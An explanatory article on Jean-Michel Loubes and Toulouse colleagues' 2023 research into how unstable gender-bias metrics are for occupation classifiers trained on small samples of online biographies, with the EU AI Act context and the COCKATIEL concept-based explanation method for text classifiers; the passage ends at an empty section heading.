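# Jean-Michel Loubes and colleagues on gender bias and explainability in text classifiers

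## The researchers, the biography dataset and three measures of a gender gap

Jean-Michel Loubes is a French mathematician in Toulouse who works on statistics and the fairness of machine learning. In 2023 Loubes, Fanny Jourdan, Laurent Risser and Nicholas Asher published two papers about text classifiers, models that assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, they trained 200 classifiers on samples of online biographies to see whether the standard measures of gender bias are reliable when data are scarce. The COCKATIEL paper, which they wrote with Agustin Picard and Thomas Fel, is about whether a classifier's reasons can be explained in terms that people understand.

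The COCKATIEL paper uses beer and film reviews in its experiments and does not measure gender bias. Jourdan (2024) links gender bias and explainability most clearly in a doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, which presents the search for explanations as a response to what the fairness metrics had failed to capture in the biographies.

### The Toulouse group

Loubes worked in theoretical statistics before turning to fairness. A speaker biography from BCAM (2025), the Basque centre for applied mathematics, lists a 2001 doctorate from Toulouse on adaptive M-estimation; M-estimators fit a model by minimising a loss over the data. Loubes is now a research director at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, on leave from a professorship in Toulouse, and previously held a chair in fair and robust machine learning at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural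 Intelligence Toulouse Institute, according to a personal home page (Loubes, 2025). ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* describes the aim as developing algorithms that predict well, show no bias in their output and come with the theoretical guarantees that certification would need. Much of the chair's published work uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another with the least movement. In fairness research, it can be used to measure how far a model's outputs for women are from its outputs for men, and to reduce that distance.

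Jourdan was the group's doctoral student and the first author of both 2023 papers. Loubes is third of the four authors on the biography study. Asher, of the Toulouse computer science laboratory IRIT, was scientific director of ANITI and directed Jourdan's thesis. Risser, an AI research engineer at the city's mathematics institute, co-directed it. Loubes did not supervise the thesis, so the work on gender bias belongs at least as much to the other three as to him.

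### From language model to occupation classifier

Most text classifiers now start out as language models trained for another purpose. The biography study uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT's developers trained it on about 11,000 unpublished books and English Wikipedia, using BERT's outputs as training targets. The model turns a text, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations.

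To turn this network into a classifier, an engineer adds a final layer that converts the activations into one score per class and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The engineer then feeds in texts whose class is already known. For each text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and an optimisation routine adjusts the original weights and those of the new layer to reduce this loss. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, needs far less data than the first.

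Using any pattern that helps predict the occupation will lower that loss, and gender is one such pattern, even though the loss doesn't refer to it. If 85% of the surgeons in the training data are men, then "he" is weak evidence for "surgeon".

### The Bios dataset

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with two capitalised words, taken as a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's standard list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, dropped duplicate biographies and merged some job variants, so an economics professor counts as a professor. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens. The occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors.

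Each biography's opening sentence supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the text after it. In the authors' invented example, the first sentence calls Nancy Lee a registered nurse. The rest mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the correct output is "nurse".

The biographies in *Bias in Bios* come from the open web, although Jourdan's thesis abstract calls them LinkedIn biographies. Two of the paper's nine authors worked at LinkedIn.

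The gender labels come from the pronouns, which works because people usually write such biographies in the third person. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as the subject's likely self-identification, but concede that they cannot be sure the subject wrote the text. The labels are binary, and the authors acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither label.

They trained three kinds of occupation classifier, from a simple model that uses only which words occur to a recurrent neural network, a common design for text before models like BERT. In all three, where women are the minority in an occupation, the classifier correctly labels a smaller share of the women than of the men, and where men are the minority the gap is reversed. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and this gap was between 0.82 and 0.86.

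Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simple word model correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Correctly labelled women were therefore about 8% of all surgeons (0.146 × 0.545), and correctly labelled men about 61% (0.854 × 0.71). A recruiter who relied on this classifier to find surgeons would get a pool that was 11.6% women, down from 14.6%. Loubes and colleagues also simulated repeated use, using the people correctly labelled in each round as the candidates for the next, and the minority's share shrank further every time.

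To test how much of this comes from gender indicators, the words that state gender outright, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped indicators such as "she" and "he", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They also trained classifiers on text with the indicators deleted. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the correlation with the share of women was still 0.71 to 0.74. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a separate model could predict gender from the stripped text 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the best clues.

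Members of the Toulouse group had seen the same problem in tabular data. In their 2021 slides, *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, Loubes and Risser used records of 48,842 people to predict income as a proxy for creditworthiness. Deleting the column for sex left the bias unchanged because other columns correlate with sex. In *Can I trust my algorithm?*, Loubes and Risser (2023) used Bios to illustrate decisions that are accurate but unfair.

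The 2019 percentages come from classifiers that few people would build today, but the dataset and the way of measuring were still used in 2024. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) computes the gap for the same 28 occupations on fine-tuned language models.

### Group parity, true positive rate and predictive parity

De-Arteaga and colleagues relied on a single measure of the gap. Jourdan and colleagues use three. Write Y for a person's real occupation, Ŷ for the occupation that the classifier outputs and G for gender. For a gender g and an occupation y:

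Group parity: GP = P(Ŷ = y | G = g)

True positive rate: TPR = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Predictive parity: PP = P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = g)

For surgeons, GP is the share of all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons. TPR is the share of female surgeons whom it labels as surgeons, which matters to a surgeon who hopes a recruiter will find her. PP is the share of women labelled as surgeons who really are surgeons, so a recruiter can use it to judge how far to rely on the label.

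The gender gap for each measure is the value for women minus the value for men. A gap of zero means parity, and a negative gap means women fare worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures for surgeons give a TPR gap of 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points.

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can have a GP gap, so the gap does not by itself show that one gender fares worse. In Bios, 15% of surgeons are women. The same proportion would hold in a population of 10,000 women, 60 of them surgeons, and 10,000 men, 340 of them surgeons. A perfect classifier would label exactly those 400 people as surgeons. Its TPR and PP would be 100% for both genders, so both gaps would be zero. Its GP would be 0.6% for women and 3.4% for men, a gap of −2.8 points, which equals the difference in base rates, the shares of women and of men who hold the job.

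The classifier can reach a GP gap of zero only by making errors. It could label 280 women who are not surgeons as surgeons, or it could miss 280 of the men who are.

| Classifier | GP gap | TPR gap | PP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −2.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Labels 280 other women as surgeons | 0 | 0 | −82.4 points |
| Misses 280 male surgeons | 0 | +82.4 points | 0 |

The arithmetic behind the table is general. For either gender,

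GP × PP = base rate × TPR,

because both sides give the people correctly labelled as surgeons as a fraction of everyone of that gender. If TPR and PP are the same for women and men, and TPR is not zero, then GP has to differ in the same ratio as the base rates. No classifier that finds any surgeons at all can bring all three gaps to zero unless surgeons are equally common among women and men.

This is closely related to the better-known result that when base rates differ and a classifier makes mistakes, it generally cannot have predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at the same time. Jourdan and colleagues cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), who also co-wrote *Bias in Bios*.

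### Recruitment under the AI Act

Jourdan and colleagues chose the task for practical reasons. They point out that companies already predict jobs from online profiles to recommend vacancies, and that the European Union's AI Act tightly regulates recruitment software. However, they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, and their figures for fines and some of their article numbers differ from those in the adopted law.

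The adopted Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. Point 4(a) of its Annex III classes AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, with exceptions for narrow tasks such as scheduling interviews. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. The page classes a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters as high-risk, along with one that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, but not a tool that only the candidate uses to find a suitable opening. On that reading, whether the job recommendation that Jourdan and colleagues have in mind is high-risk depends on who uses it. The reading is provisional because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026.

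Two duties are directly relevant to measuring a gender gap. Article 10(2), points (f) and (g), requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Article 9(8), which was 9(7) in the proposal, requires them to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the Commission's *Article 9* page. Penalties have moved from Article 71 to Article 99.

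None of this binds a recruitment system yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. (Loubes has taken part in the European standards bodies' work on AI since 2024.) A system already on the market by that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also replaced Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, with a broader Article 4a. That change matters more for race or health than for gender, because EU data protection law does not treat gender as a special category of data.

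Article 9(8) does not specify a metric. Jourdan and colleagues worry that a developer can therefore optimise for one measure, declare the system fair and miss what the other measures would have shown. A developer who tested only for a GP gap of zero would reject the perfect surgeon classifier in the table above and approve the other two.

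## Training 200 classifiers to test the fairness metrics

In *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, Jourdan, Pons and colleagues point out that discussions of fairness metrics mostly assume large datasets, whereas industrial language projects often use small ones. They note that because labelling text costs money, teams tend to stop once their classifier is accurate enough. By then the teams may still have too little data to measure its bias.

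The group presented the second of these papers, a short version of the study, with Ronan Pons at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness in June 2023. It covers the results on sample size but leaves out the experiment on gender indicators. The full paper followed in July at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in Toronto.

### Fifty samples at each of four sizes

The group drew 50 random samples from Bios at each of four sizes: 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. Every sample kept the full dataset's share of each gender in each occupation. For example, female surgeons account for 2,002 of the 388,862 biographies the group started from, or 0.51%, so each sample of 10,000 contained 51. The group used 70% of each sample to fine-tune one DistilBERT classifier and the other 30% to test it. All 200 classifiers had the same design and training settings, including five passes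 through the training data.

Accuracy ranged from 72% to 86%, which is good for a choice among 28 occupations, but it was much worse for surgeons in the smallest samples. The table combines the paper's counts of people labelled as surgeons with the numbers of real surgeons, estimated from their share of the dataset.

| Sample size | Test set | Real surgeons | Of these, women | Labelled as surgeons |
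|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 103 | 15 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 206 | 31 | 115 |
| 50,000 | 15,000 | 515 | 77 | 334 |
| 120,000 | 36,000 | 1,235 | 185 | 903 |

At the smallest size, the classifier labelled 41 people as surgeons, and 30 of them were surgeons. Those 30 were about 29% of the surgeons in its test set.

### Gaps that change sign

The gender gaps varied more from one classifier to the next as the samples got smaller. Most of the small-sample classifiers had a negative TPR gap for surgeons, but some had a positive one. For physicians, the GP gap was usually positive and sometimes negative. In Jourdan and colleagues' plots for surgeons, the TPR axis runs from −40 to +30 percentage points and the PP axis from −100 to +40. A company with one small dataset would see only one value from such a range, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which gender fares worse.

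With 120,000 biographies, all three average gaps were negative for surgeons, as Jourdan and colleagues had expected. For physicians, 49.5% of whom are women, they had expected zero or negative gaps, but all three were positive. They conclude that the models discriminated against men and that developers should not trust their intuitions about bias.

The positive GP gap is less surprising than the positive TPR and PP gaps. Physicians make up 10.35% of the biographies and women 46.1% of the subjects, according to the dataset card for De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Physicians are therefore about 11.1% of the women and 9.7% of the men, so even a perfect classifier would have a GP gap of +1.4 points. Base rates alone would not produce the other two gaps.

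For software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses, the same classifiers, trained on 120,000 biographies, also favoured women on average by one metric and men by another. More data will not necessarily fix this, because the three gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ between women and men.

### Replacing every first name with Camille

Jourdan and colleagues then checked how the metrics respond to a common remedy, neutralising the gender indicators. They changed every first name to Camille and made all the pronouns and titles match one gender, creating one version of the dataset where everyone was "she" and another where everyone was "he". They replaced these words rather than deleting them because DistilBERT is sensitive to sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Both versions remove the explicit difference between women and men, although the rest of a biography can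 still reveal gender.

DistilBERT had already learned from ordinary gendered text, so the choice of version might have mattered. The group trained one classifier on each version and found no statistically significant difference between their predictions. With only one classifier per version, the test could have missed a small effect.

Neutralisation shifted the TPR and GP gaps in women's favour for surgeons and physicians, the two occupations the group examined closely. The negative gaps for surgeons shrank and the positive gaps for physicians grew. Neutralisation shifted the PP gaps in men's favour, making the gap more negative for surgeons and less positive for physicians. TPR and PP clearly moved in opposite directions for 14 of the 25 occupations the group plotted, including nurses, teachers and journalists.

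According to the paper, this happened because the classifiers labelled more women as surgeons and physicians once the indicators had been removed. That always raises GP for women, and it raises TPR if some of the added women really hold the job. PP falls only if the added labels are less accurate than the earlier ones, so the paper is not quite right to say that PP falls by definition when more people are labelled.

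An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are 10,000 women, 100 of them surgeons, and 10,000 men, 500 of them surgeons. The classifier labels 400 men as surgeons, 360 of them correctly. Neutralisation leaves both numbers unchanged but raises the number of women labelled as surgeons from 60 to 80.

| | Women labelled | Correct | GP gap | TPR gap | PP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 51 | −3.4 points | −21 points | −5 points |
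| After, if 12 of the 20 added are surgeons | 80 | 63 | −3.2 points | −9 points | −11.3 points |
| After, if 19 of the 20 added are surgeons | 80 | 70 | −3.2 points | −2 points | −2.5 points |

The second row shows the pattern the group found. It is also the more likely outcome, because the added women tend to be borderline cases whom the classifier had previously rejected partly for the word "she". In the third row, all three gaps shrink.

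The change in the second row helps female surgeons who hope to be found, but not recruiters who rely on the label.

### How much of the spread is sampling error

The small test sets alone could produce most of this instability. When a rate m is estimated on n people, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, called the standard error, is √(m(1 − m)/n), a textbook formula given by Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors.

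A 10,000-biography sample leaves 15 female and 88 male surgeons to test on. If the classifier finds 29% of each, then

women: √(0.29 × 0.71 / 15) ≈ 0.117

men: √(0.29 × 0.71 / 88) ≈ 0.048

TPR gap: √(0.117² + 0.048²) ≈ 0.13

The standard error of the gap is 13 percentage points. If a classifier had no gap, about a third of samples would show a gap of more than 13 points in either direction. If the true gap were −10 points, about one sample in five would show a gap in women's favour. With 120,000 biographies, there are 185 female surgeons to test on, and the standard error is at most 4 points.

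The same calculation works for the other two metrics, with different denominators. For women, GP is a share of all 1,383 women in the test set, and PP is a share of the women labelled as surgeons, about six if women are 15% of the 41.

| Surgeons, 10,000 biographies | Women in the denominator | Calculated standard error | "Variance" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP gap | 1,383 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
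| TPR gap | 15 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| PP gap | 6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The last column needs two corrections. The paper attributes the 0.1 to GP a second time, evidently meaning TPR. The figures also make sense only as standard deviations. The surgeon GP gaps in the plot span only about 0.04, so their standard deviation can't exceed about 0.02, or their variance about 0.0004. Jourdan repeats both errors in the thesis. As standard deviations, the TPR and PP figures are close to what the small test sets alone would produce, though the match is only rough because the paper does not tie its figures to one occupation.

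The denominators explain the steadiness of GP much better than Jourdan and colleagues' own account does. They argue that GP uses all 41 people labelled as surgeons, while TPR and PP use only the 30 who really are surgeons and so lose about 27% of the information. But losing 27% of the observations would raise a standard error by only about 17%, and the reported spread for TPR is ten times that for GP. In a study of fairness audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, also conclude that the effective sample size for a TPR gap is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, however large that group is overall.

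### Is group parity safer on small samples?

Jourdan and colleagues recommend GP for small datasets because its spread is low. However, GP gaps are also small. Surgeons are about 3% of the biographies, so no realistic classifier could have a GP gap of 20 points for them, and a spread of one point can be large relative to the gap.

The effect of sampling noise is clearer for physicians. In a test set of 3,000, the standard error of their GP gap is about 1.1 points, and a perfect classifier's gap is 1.4 points. That is enough noise to reverse the gap's sign in roughly one sample in ten, and the gap was negative in some of the small samples.

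GP does better for surgeons. If six of the 41 people labelled as surgeons are women, the gap is −1.7 points with a standard error of 0.4, so even one small sample would usually be enough to tell it from zero. But the gap mostly reflects the shortage of female surgeons in the data, since even a perfect classifier would have a GP gap of −4.3 points on Bios. The classifier trained on 12 times as much data (120,000 biographies) labels 903 people as surgeons, and with the same share of women among them, its gap would be −3.1 points. Judged by GP alone, the classifier trained on less data looks fairer, even though it misses seven surgeons in ten, because it labels so few people as surgeons.

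Loubes and colleagues qualify this advice in their limitations section. They write that choosing a metric by sample size "may sometimes be inappropriate", because each metric measures a different property and its meaning in the application should guide the choice. They want robustness treated as extra information. On this view, an employer worried about overlooking female surgeons should measure the TPR gap, even though it is noisy, and report its uncertainty.

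### Limits of the design

The paper does not mention some weaknesses of the design. The most important is that the training and test sets shrink together. A classifier from a 10,000-biography sample is both trained and tested on fewer biographies, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Both effects are visible in the counts. Between the smallest and largest samples, the number of surgeons in the test set grows 12-fold and the number labelled as surgeons grows 22-fold. The group could have tested every classifier on the same large set of unused biographies, since even a sample of 120,000 leaves almost 269,000. The calculation above suggests that test-set noise dominates at the smallest size, but it cannot explain why the average gaps also changed with sample size.

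Two samples of 120,000 from a pool of 388,862 share about 31% of their biographies on average, compared with under 3% for two samples of 10,000, so part of the stability at the largest sample size comes from reusing the same people. This overlap also affects the t-tests, the standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance. The group reports all its comparisons as significant at the 5% level, but an ordinary t-test assumes independent observations.

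The claim that the instability extends to all occupations is weaker than it looks, because the plot of spread by sample size leaves out 15 of the 28. The group kept only occupations in which every classifier had labelled at least one woman and one man. Most of the excluded occupations are small, such as rappers and paralegals, and their gaps are probably the least stable. The plot also omits software engineers and attorneys, two of the five occupations on which the metrics most visibly disagree.

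### Later work on small groups

Later research supports the main finding, that a single gap measured on a few people is unreliable. Researchers mostly recommend putting a confidence interval around the gap, which takes less computation than training 50 classifiers. Before the Bios study, Loubes had proposed confidence intervals for disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' GP rates, in a 2018 paper with Philippe Besse, Eustasio del Barrio and Paula Gordaliza.

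Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, extend that approach to other metrics and to very small groups. For large groups they use a normal approximation, and when any of the relevant counts is below 30 they switch to a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. They tried the method on criminal-justice and census data, retraining a classifier on 20 random splits of each. For one small group of defendants, a fixed threshold of 10 points on the GP gap would have indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. For one group in the census data, however, the test's result also changed with the split.

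Their results are another reason not to treat GP as safe. When a classifier gives 90% of the population the unfavourable output, the test cannot find that a group is at a disadvantage unless the group has at least 35 members, even if all of them get that output. For an output as rare as "surgeon", at 3.4% of people, the minimum is about 106 members. A small Bios test set has 1,383 women, well above that minimum, but it might have too few women of a particular ethnic background.

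*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) defines the "significant excess" of a gap as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or as zero if the interval contains zero. For example, a TPR gap of −15 points with a standard error of 13, as in the small Bios samples, has a 95% interval from about −40 to +10, so the excess is zero. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −23 to −7 and the excess is 7 points.

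A score of zero here means only that the data cannot establish a gap, so someone still has to decide how to judge the classifier. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two policies for deciding whether a classifier meets a required level of performance. An "optimist" presumes that it does for every group until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it does not. When a developer has little data, the choice of policy matters more than the estimate. With 15 female surgeons and an estimated TPR of 29%, for example, the optimist would accept any claimed TPR up to about 48%, while the pessimist would accept nothing above about 10%.

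Some researchers exclude groups that are too small. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), a study of classifiers that output a set of possible answers, uses Bios and keeps an occupation only if the test set includes at least 200 women and 200 men who work in it. That rule would exclude surgeons from all the Toulouse samples, because even the largest have only about 185 female surgeons in the test set.

Intervals of this kind treat the classifier as fixed, although training it again could give a different gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured this variation in speech recognition by training a system six times, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, the group with the most transcription errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. On a separate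 test of accents, enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval nine times narrower but barely changed the spread between runs. Doubling and diversifying the training data reduced the spread for most groups.

Six runs of a speech model can't show how large this effect is for DistilBERT on biographies, but they support the more demanding part of Jourdan and colleagues' advice, which is to train enough models to see how much the metric varies.

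## COCKATIEL: explaining a text classifier through concepts

A gender gap does not show what in a biography led the classifier to its output. Neutralising the gender indicators tests whether they affect the output, but researchers must first suspect that they do. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the reasons for a classifier's output from its activations, without choosing candidates in advance, and to express them as concepts. A concept here is a direction in the activations that should correspond to an idea a person can recognise, such as "boring film". The paper cites *Bias in Bios* as a reason for wanting such explanations, but tests them only on reviews.

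### From heatmaps to concepts

Jourdan and colleagues distrusted two common kinds of explanation that point to individual words. An attention map shows the weights a transformer such as BERT uses to combine information from different words. Different weights can produce the same output, so the map may not show what the network relied on. A word attribution scores each word by its effect on the output, but a small change to the text can change the scores sharply, and an adversary can manipulate them.

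Even a reliable attribution shows only where the evidence is, not which concepts the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap of the important regions did not explain the mistake. The CRAFT method traced it to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of shovels, where people are often clearing snow.

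They also tested CRAFT on people, who studied a classifier's outputs with explanations and then predicted its outputs on new images. For huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who saw none, compared with 1.34 times for the best attribution method. CRAFT was only slightly ahead for leaves (1.15 against 1.13), and for two kinds of fox its explanations made people less accurate (0.87).

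COCKATIEL adapts this approach from images to text. It finds and ranks concepts as CRAFT does but uses a simpler technique to locate them in the input.

### Finding the concepts

The method splits a trained classifier into a first part, h, which turns a text into the p activations of the last layer before classification, and a second part, c, which turns those activations into class scores. To explain a class, the user collects texts that the classifier assigned to it, rightly or wrongly, and either keeps them whole or splits them into sentences of at least six words. Running n such excerpts through h gives a table A with n rows and p columns.

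Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ UWᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative

W has one column for each concept, and the user chooses the number of concepts. U has one row for each excerpt, and the entries in that row, called coefficients, give the strength of each concept in the excerpt. The algorithm searches for the U and W that minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and UWᵀ.

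Take an invented case with three activations and two concepts, and let the columns of W be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). An excerpt with coefficients 3 and 1 then has the activations

3 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 7)

Since no entry is negative, concepts can add to one another but never cancel out. Many entries therefore tend to be zero, which makes the concepts easier to interpret. However, as Fel and colleagues note, the factorisation is generally not unique, so a second run may find different concepts.

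NMF also needs activations that are never negative. RoBERTa, the variant of BERT used in the main experiments, does not guarantee this, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to the classification part of the network. They present COCKATIEL as a way to explain a model without retraining it. But an auditor given a finished classifier without a suitable layer would have to alter it first, and would then be explaining a slightly different model.

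### Ranking the concepts

A concept that people recognise may still have little influence on the classifier. To measure its influence, COCKATIEL multiplies each concept's coefficients by a separate random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and passes the altered activations through c. Repeating this many times shows how much the class score Y varies and which masks are responsible. The total Sobol index of concept i is

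Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other masks are fixed, and the denominator is the variance when every mask can vary.

Suppose that in the invented case the class score is the sum of the first two activations. The first concept then contributes 3 and the second contributes 1, so Y = 3M₁ + M₂. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, which gives

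Var(Y) = 9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12

S₁ = (9/12) / (10/12) = 0.9

S₂ = (1/12) / (10/12) = 0.1

The first concept supplies 75% of the score but has an index of 0.9, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. The index also does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class. If the second concept lowered the score by 1 instead of raising it, both indices would stay the same.

When concepts interact, the indices can add up to more than one, because the concepts' joint effect counts towards each of their indices. For example, if Y = M₁ × M₂, each concept has an index of 4/7.

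### Finding the words behind a concept

So far the concepts are unlabeled columns of numbers. To interpret them, the method removes one word or clause at a time from a text and recalculates the coefficients while keeping W fixed. If deleting "hilarious" from a film review lowered a concept's coefficient from 3 to 1, the word would score 2 for that concept.

This technique, occlusion, is itself a form of attribution, but here it measures a word's effect on a concept rather than on the final output. Jourdan and colleagues chose it because it does not use the attention weights and because it was more faithful on text than several gradient-based methods in an earlier comparison.

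A person then looks at the highest-scoring words and names the concept. For a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB film reviews, the group's names for the leading positive concepts included "the favorite movie" and "technically good/interesting movie". The negative ones included "the worst movie" and "middling movie". The group concedes that the names depend on the person choosing them. With biographies, this could determine the result of an audit, because one reader might see "nursing", "care" and "mother" as a concept about an occupation and another might see them as a concept about gender.

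The group also examined an LSTM, an older type of network, which they trained from scratch on the same reviews. COCKATIEL found a single important concept for each class, roughly "positive words" and "negative words". They take this to confirm that the LSTM represents the task more crudely than RoBERTa does. But they used five concepts for the LSTM and 20 for RoBERTa, which may explain part of the difference.

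### The test on beer reviews

To check whether COCKATIEL finds concepts that people also use, Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on beer reviews to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. Annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 of the reviews, but the classifier never saw these marks. For each aspect, the researchers selected the concept that best matched the marked passages.

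They compared the results with those of ConRAT, a classifier designed to explain its own predictions, which Antognini and Faltings (2021) introduced in *Rationalization through Concepts*. ConRAT selects several short excerpts from a review, treats each as a concept and predicts the rating from those excerpts alone. The table gives averages over the four aspects. Precision is the share of the selected text that annotators had marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the method selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

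| Method | Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL | 20 concepts | 40.6% | 58.4% | 47.0% |
| COCKATIEL | 10 concepts | 39.5% | 58.4% | 45.5% |
| ConRAT | 20-word excerpts | 43.8% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| ConRAT | 10-word excerpts | 38.2% | 17.6% | 23.8% |

COCKATIEL's advantage over ConRAT is in recall. ConRAT has higher precision with 20-word excerpts, although the COCKATIEL paper claims that its method does better on precision, recall and F1.

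The paper also pairs the first row with the third and the second with the fourth, treating 20 and 10 as numbers of concepts for both methods. For ConRAT they are the numbers of words in each excerpt. Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT with ten concepts in both settings and kept the five that overlapped least. The gap between 45.5% and 23.8% therefore comes mostly from the short excerpts, since 17 of the 22 points disappear once ConRAT can select 20 words. ConRAT's precision and recall for taste imply that annotators marked about 34 words per review on that aspect, so a ten-word excerpt could contain at most about 30% of them.

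COCKATIEL beats the better version of ConRAT by about 5 or 6 points of F1. With 20 concepts, most of that lead comes from appearance (69.4% against 55.3%), and there is practically none for palate (32.4% against 32.3%). The selection procedure may also have helped, since the group chose the best of 20 concepts for each aspect on the same 994 reviews that they used for scoring. Antognini and Faltings instead matched ConRAT's five remaining concepts to aspects by hand.

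Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a good match with the annotations does not show that the classifier relied on a concept. The classifier could, for example, represent aroma clearly but give it almost no weight in the overall rating.

### The test on film reviews

The group used IMDB reviews to test faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. They deleted concepts from RoBERTa's activations one by one, from highest to lowest Sobol index, and tracked the class score. The score fell faster than when they deleted concepts in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. Adding concepts in Sobol order also raised the score faster. The group repeated the test on ten sets of 10,000 reviews.

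These results support the ranking, but the test is easy to pass. A Sobol index already measures how the output responds when a concept's coefficient shrinks, so we would expect deleting the top-ranked concepts to have a clear effect. The group did not compare COCKATIEL with any other explanation method on this test. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues had at least compared Sobol indices with the importance scores of TCAV, an earlier concept method that uses gradients, on more than 100,000 images, and the Sobol ranking did better.

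### Language models in place of human readers

Jourdan and colleagues left simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs, for future work. Jourdan and Picard returned to it two years later, without Loubes, in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of concept explanations more generally. Because experiments with people are expensive, *ConSim* used language models in place of human readers.

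In ConSim, the language model, or simulator, first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may then see 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts that come without explanations. Half of all the texts are ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that gives the correct answer every time should score only about 50%.

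The group compared NMF with four other ways of extracting concepts on four datasets, including a version of Bios with ten occupations. NMF ranked first overall and on every dataset with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, and it also ranked first in a smaller comparison with two Gemini models. Sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features) and independent component analysis (ICA) came next. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), two standard techniques for compressing data, ranked below giving no explanation.

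NMF won the comparison, but it could run on only two of the five classifiers, versions of DistilBERT and T5 that the group had fine-tuned with an added ReLU. On DistilBERT, the model in the biography study, using the individual activations as concepts ranked above NMF.

ConSim also tests only the first of COCKATIEL's three steps. Poché and colleagues ranked concepts with gradients instead of Sobol indices, and described each concept by the five words that most activated it instead of by occlusion. They extracted one set of concepts for all the classes, whereas COCKATIEL extracts a set for each class. A good result for NMF in this setting is encouraging for COCKATIEL, but it doesn't show whether COCKATIEL's full explanations would help a person.

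When the simulator had the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. Explanations helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

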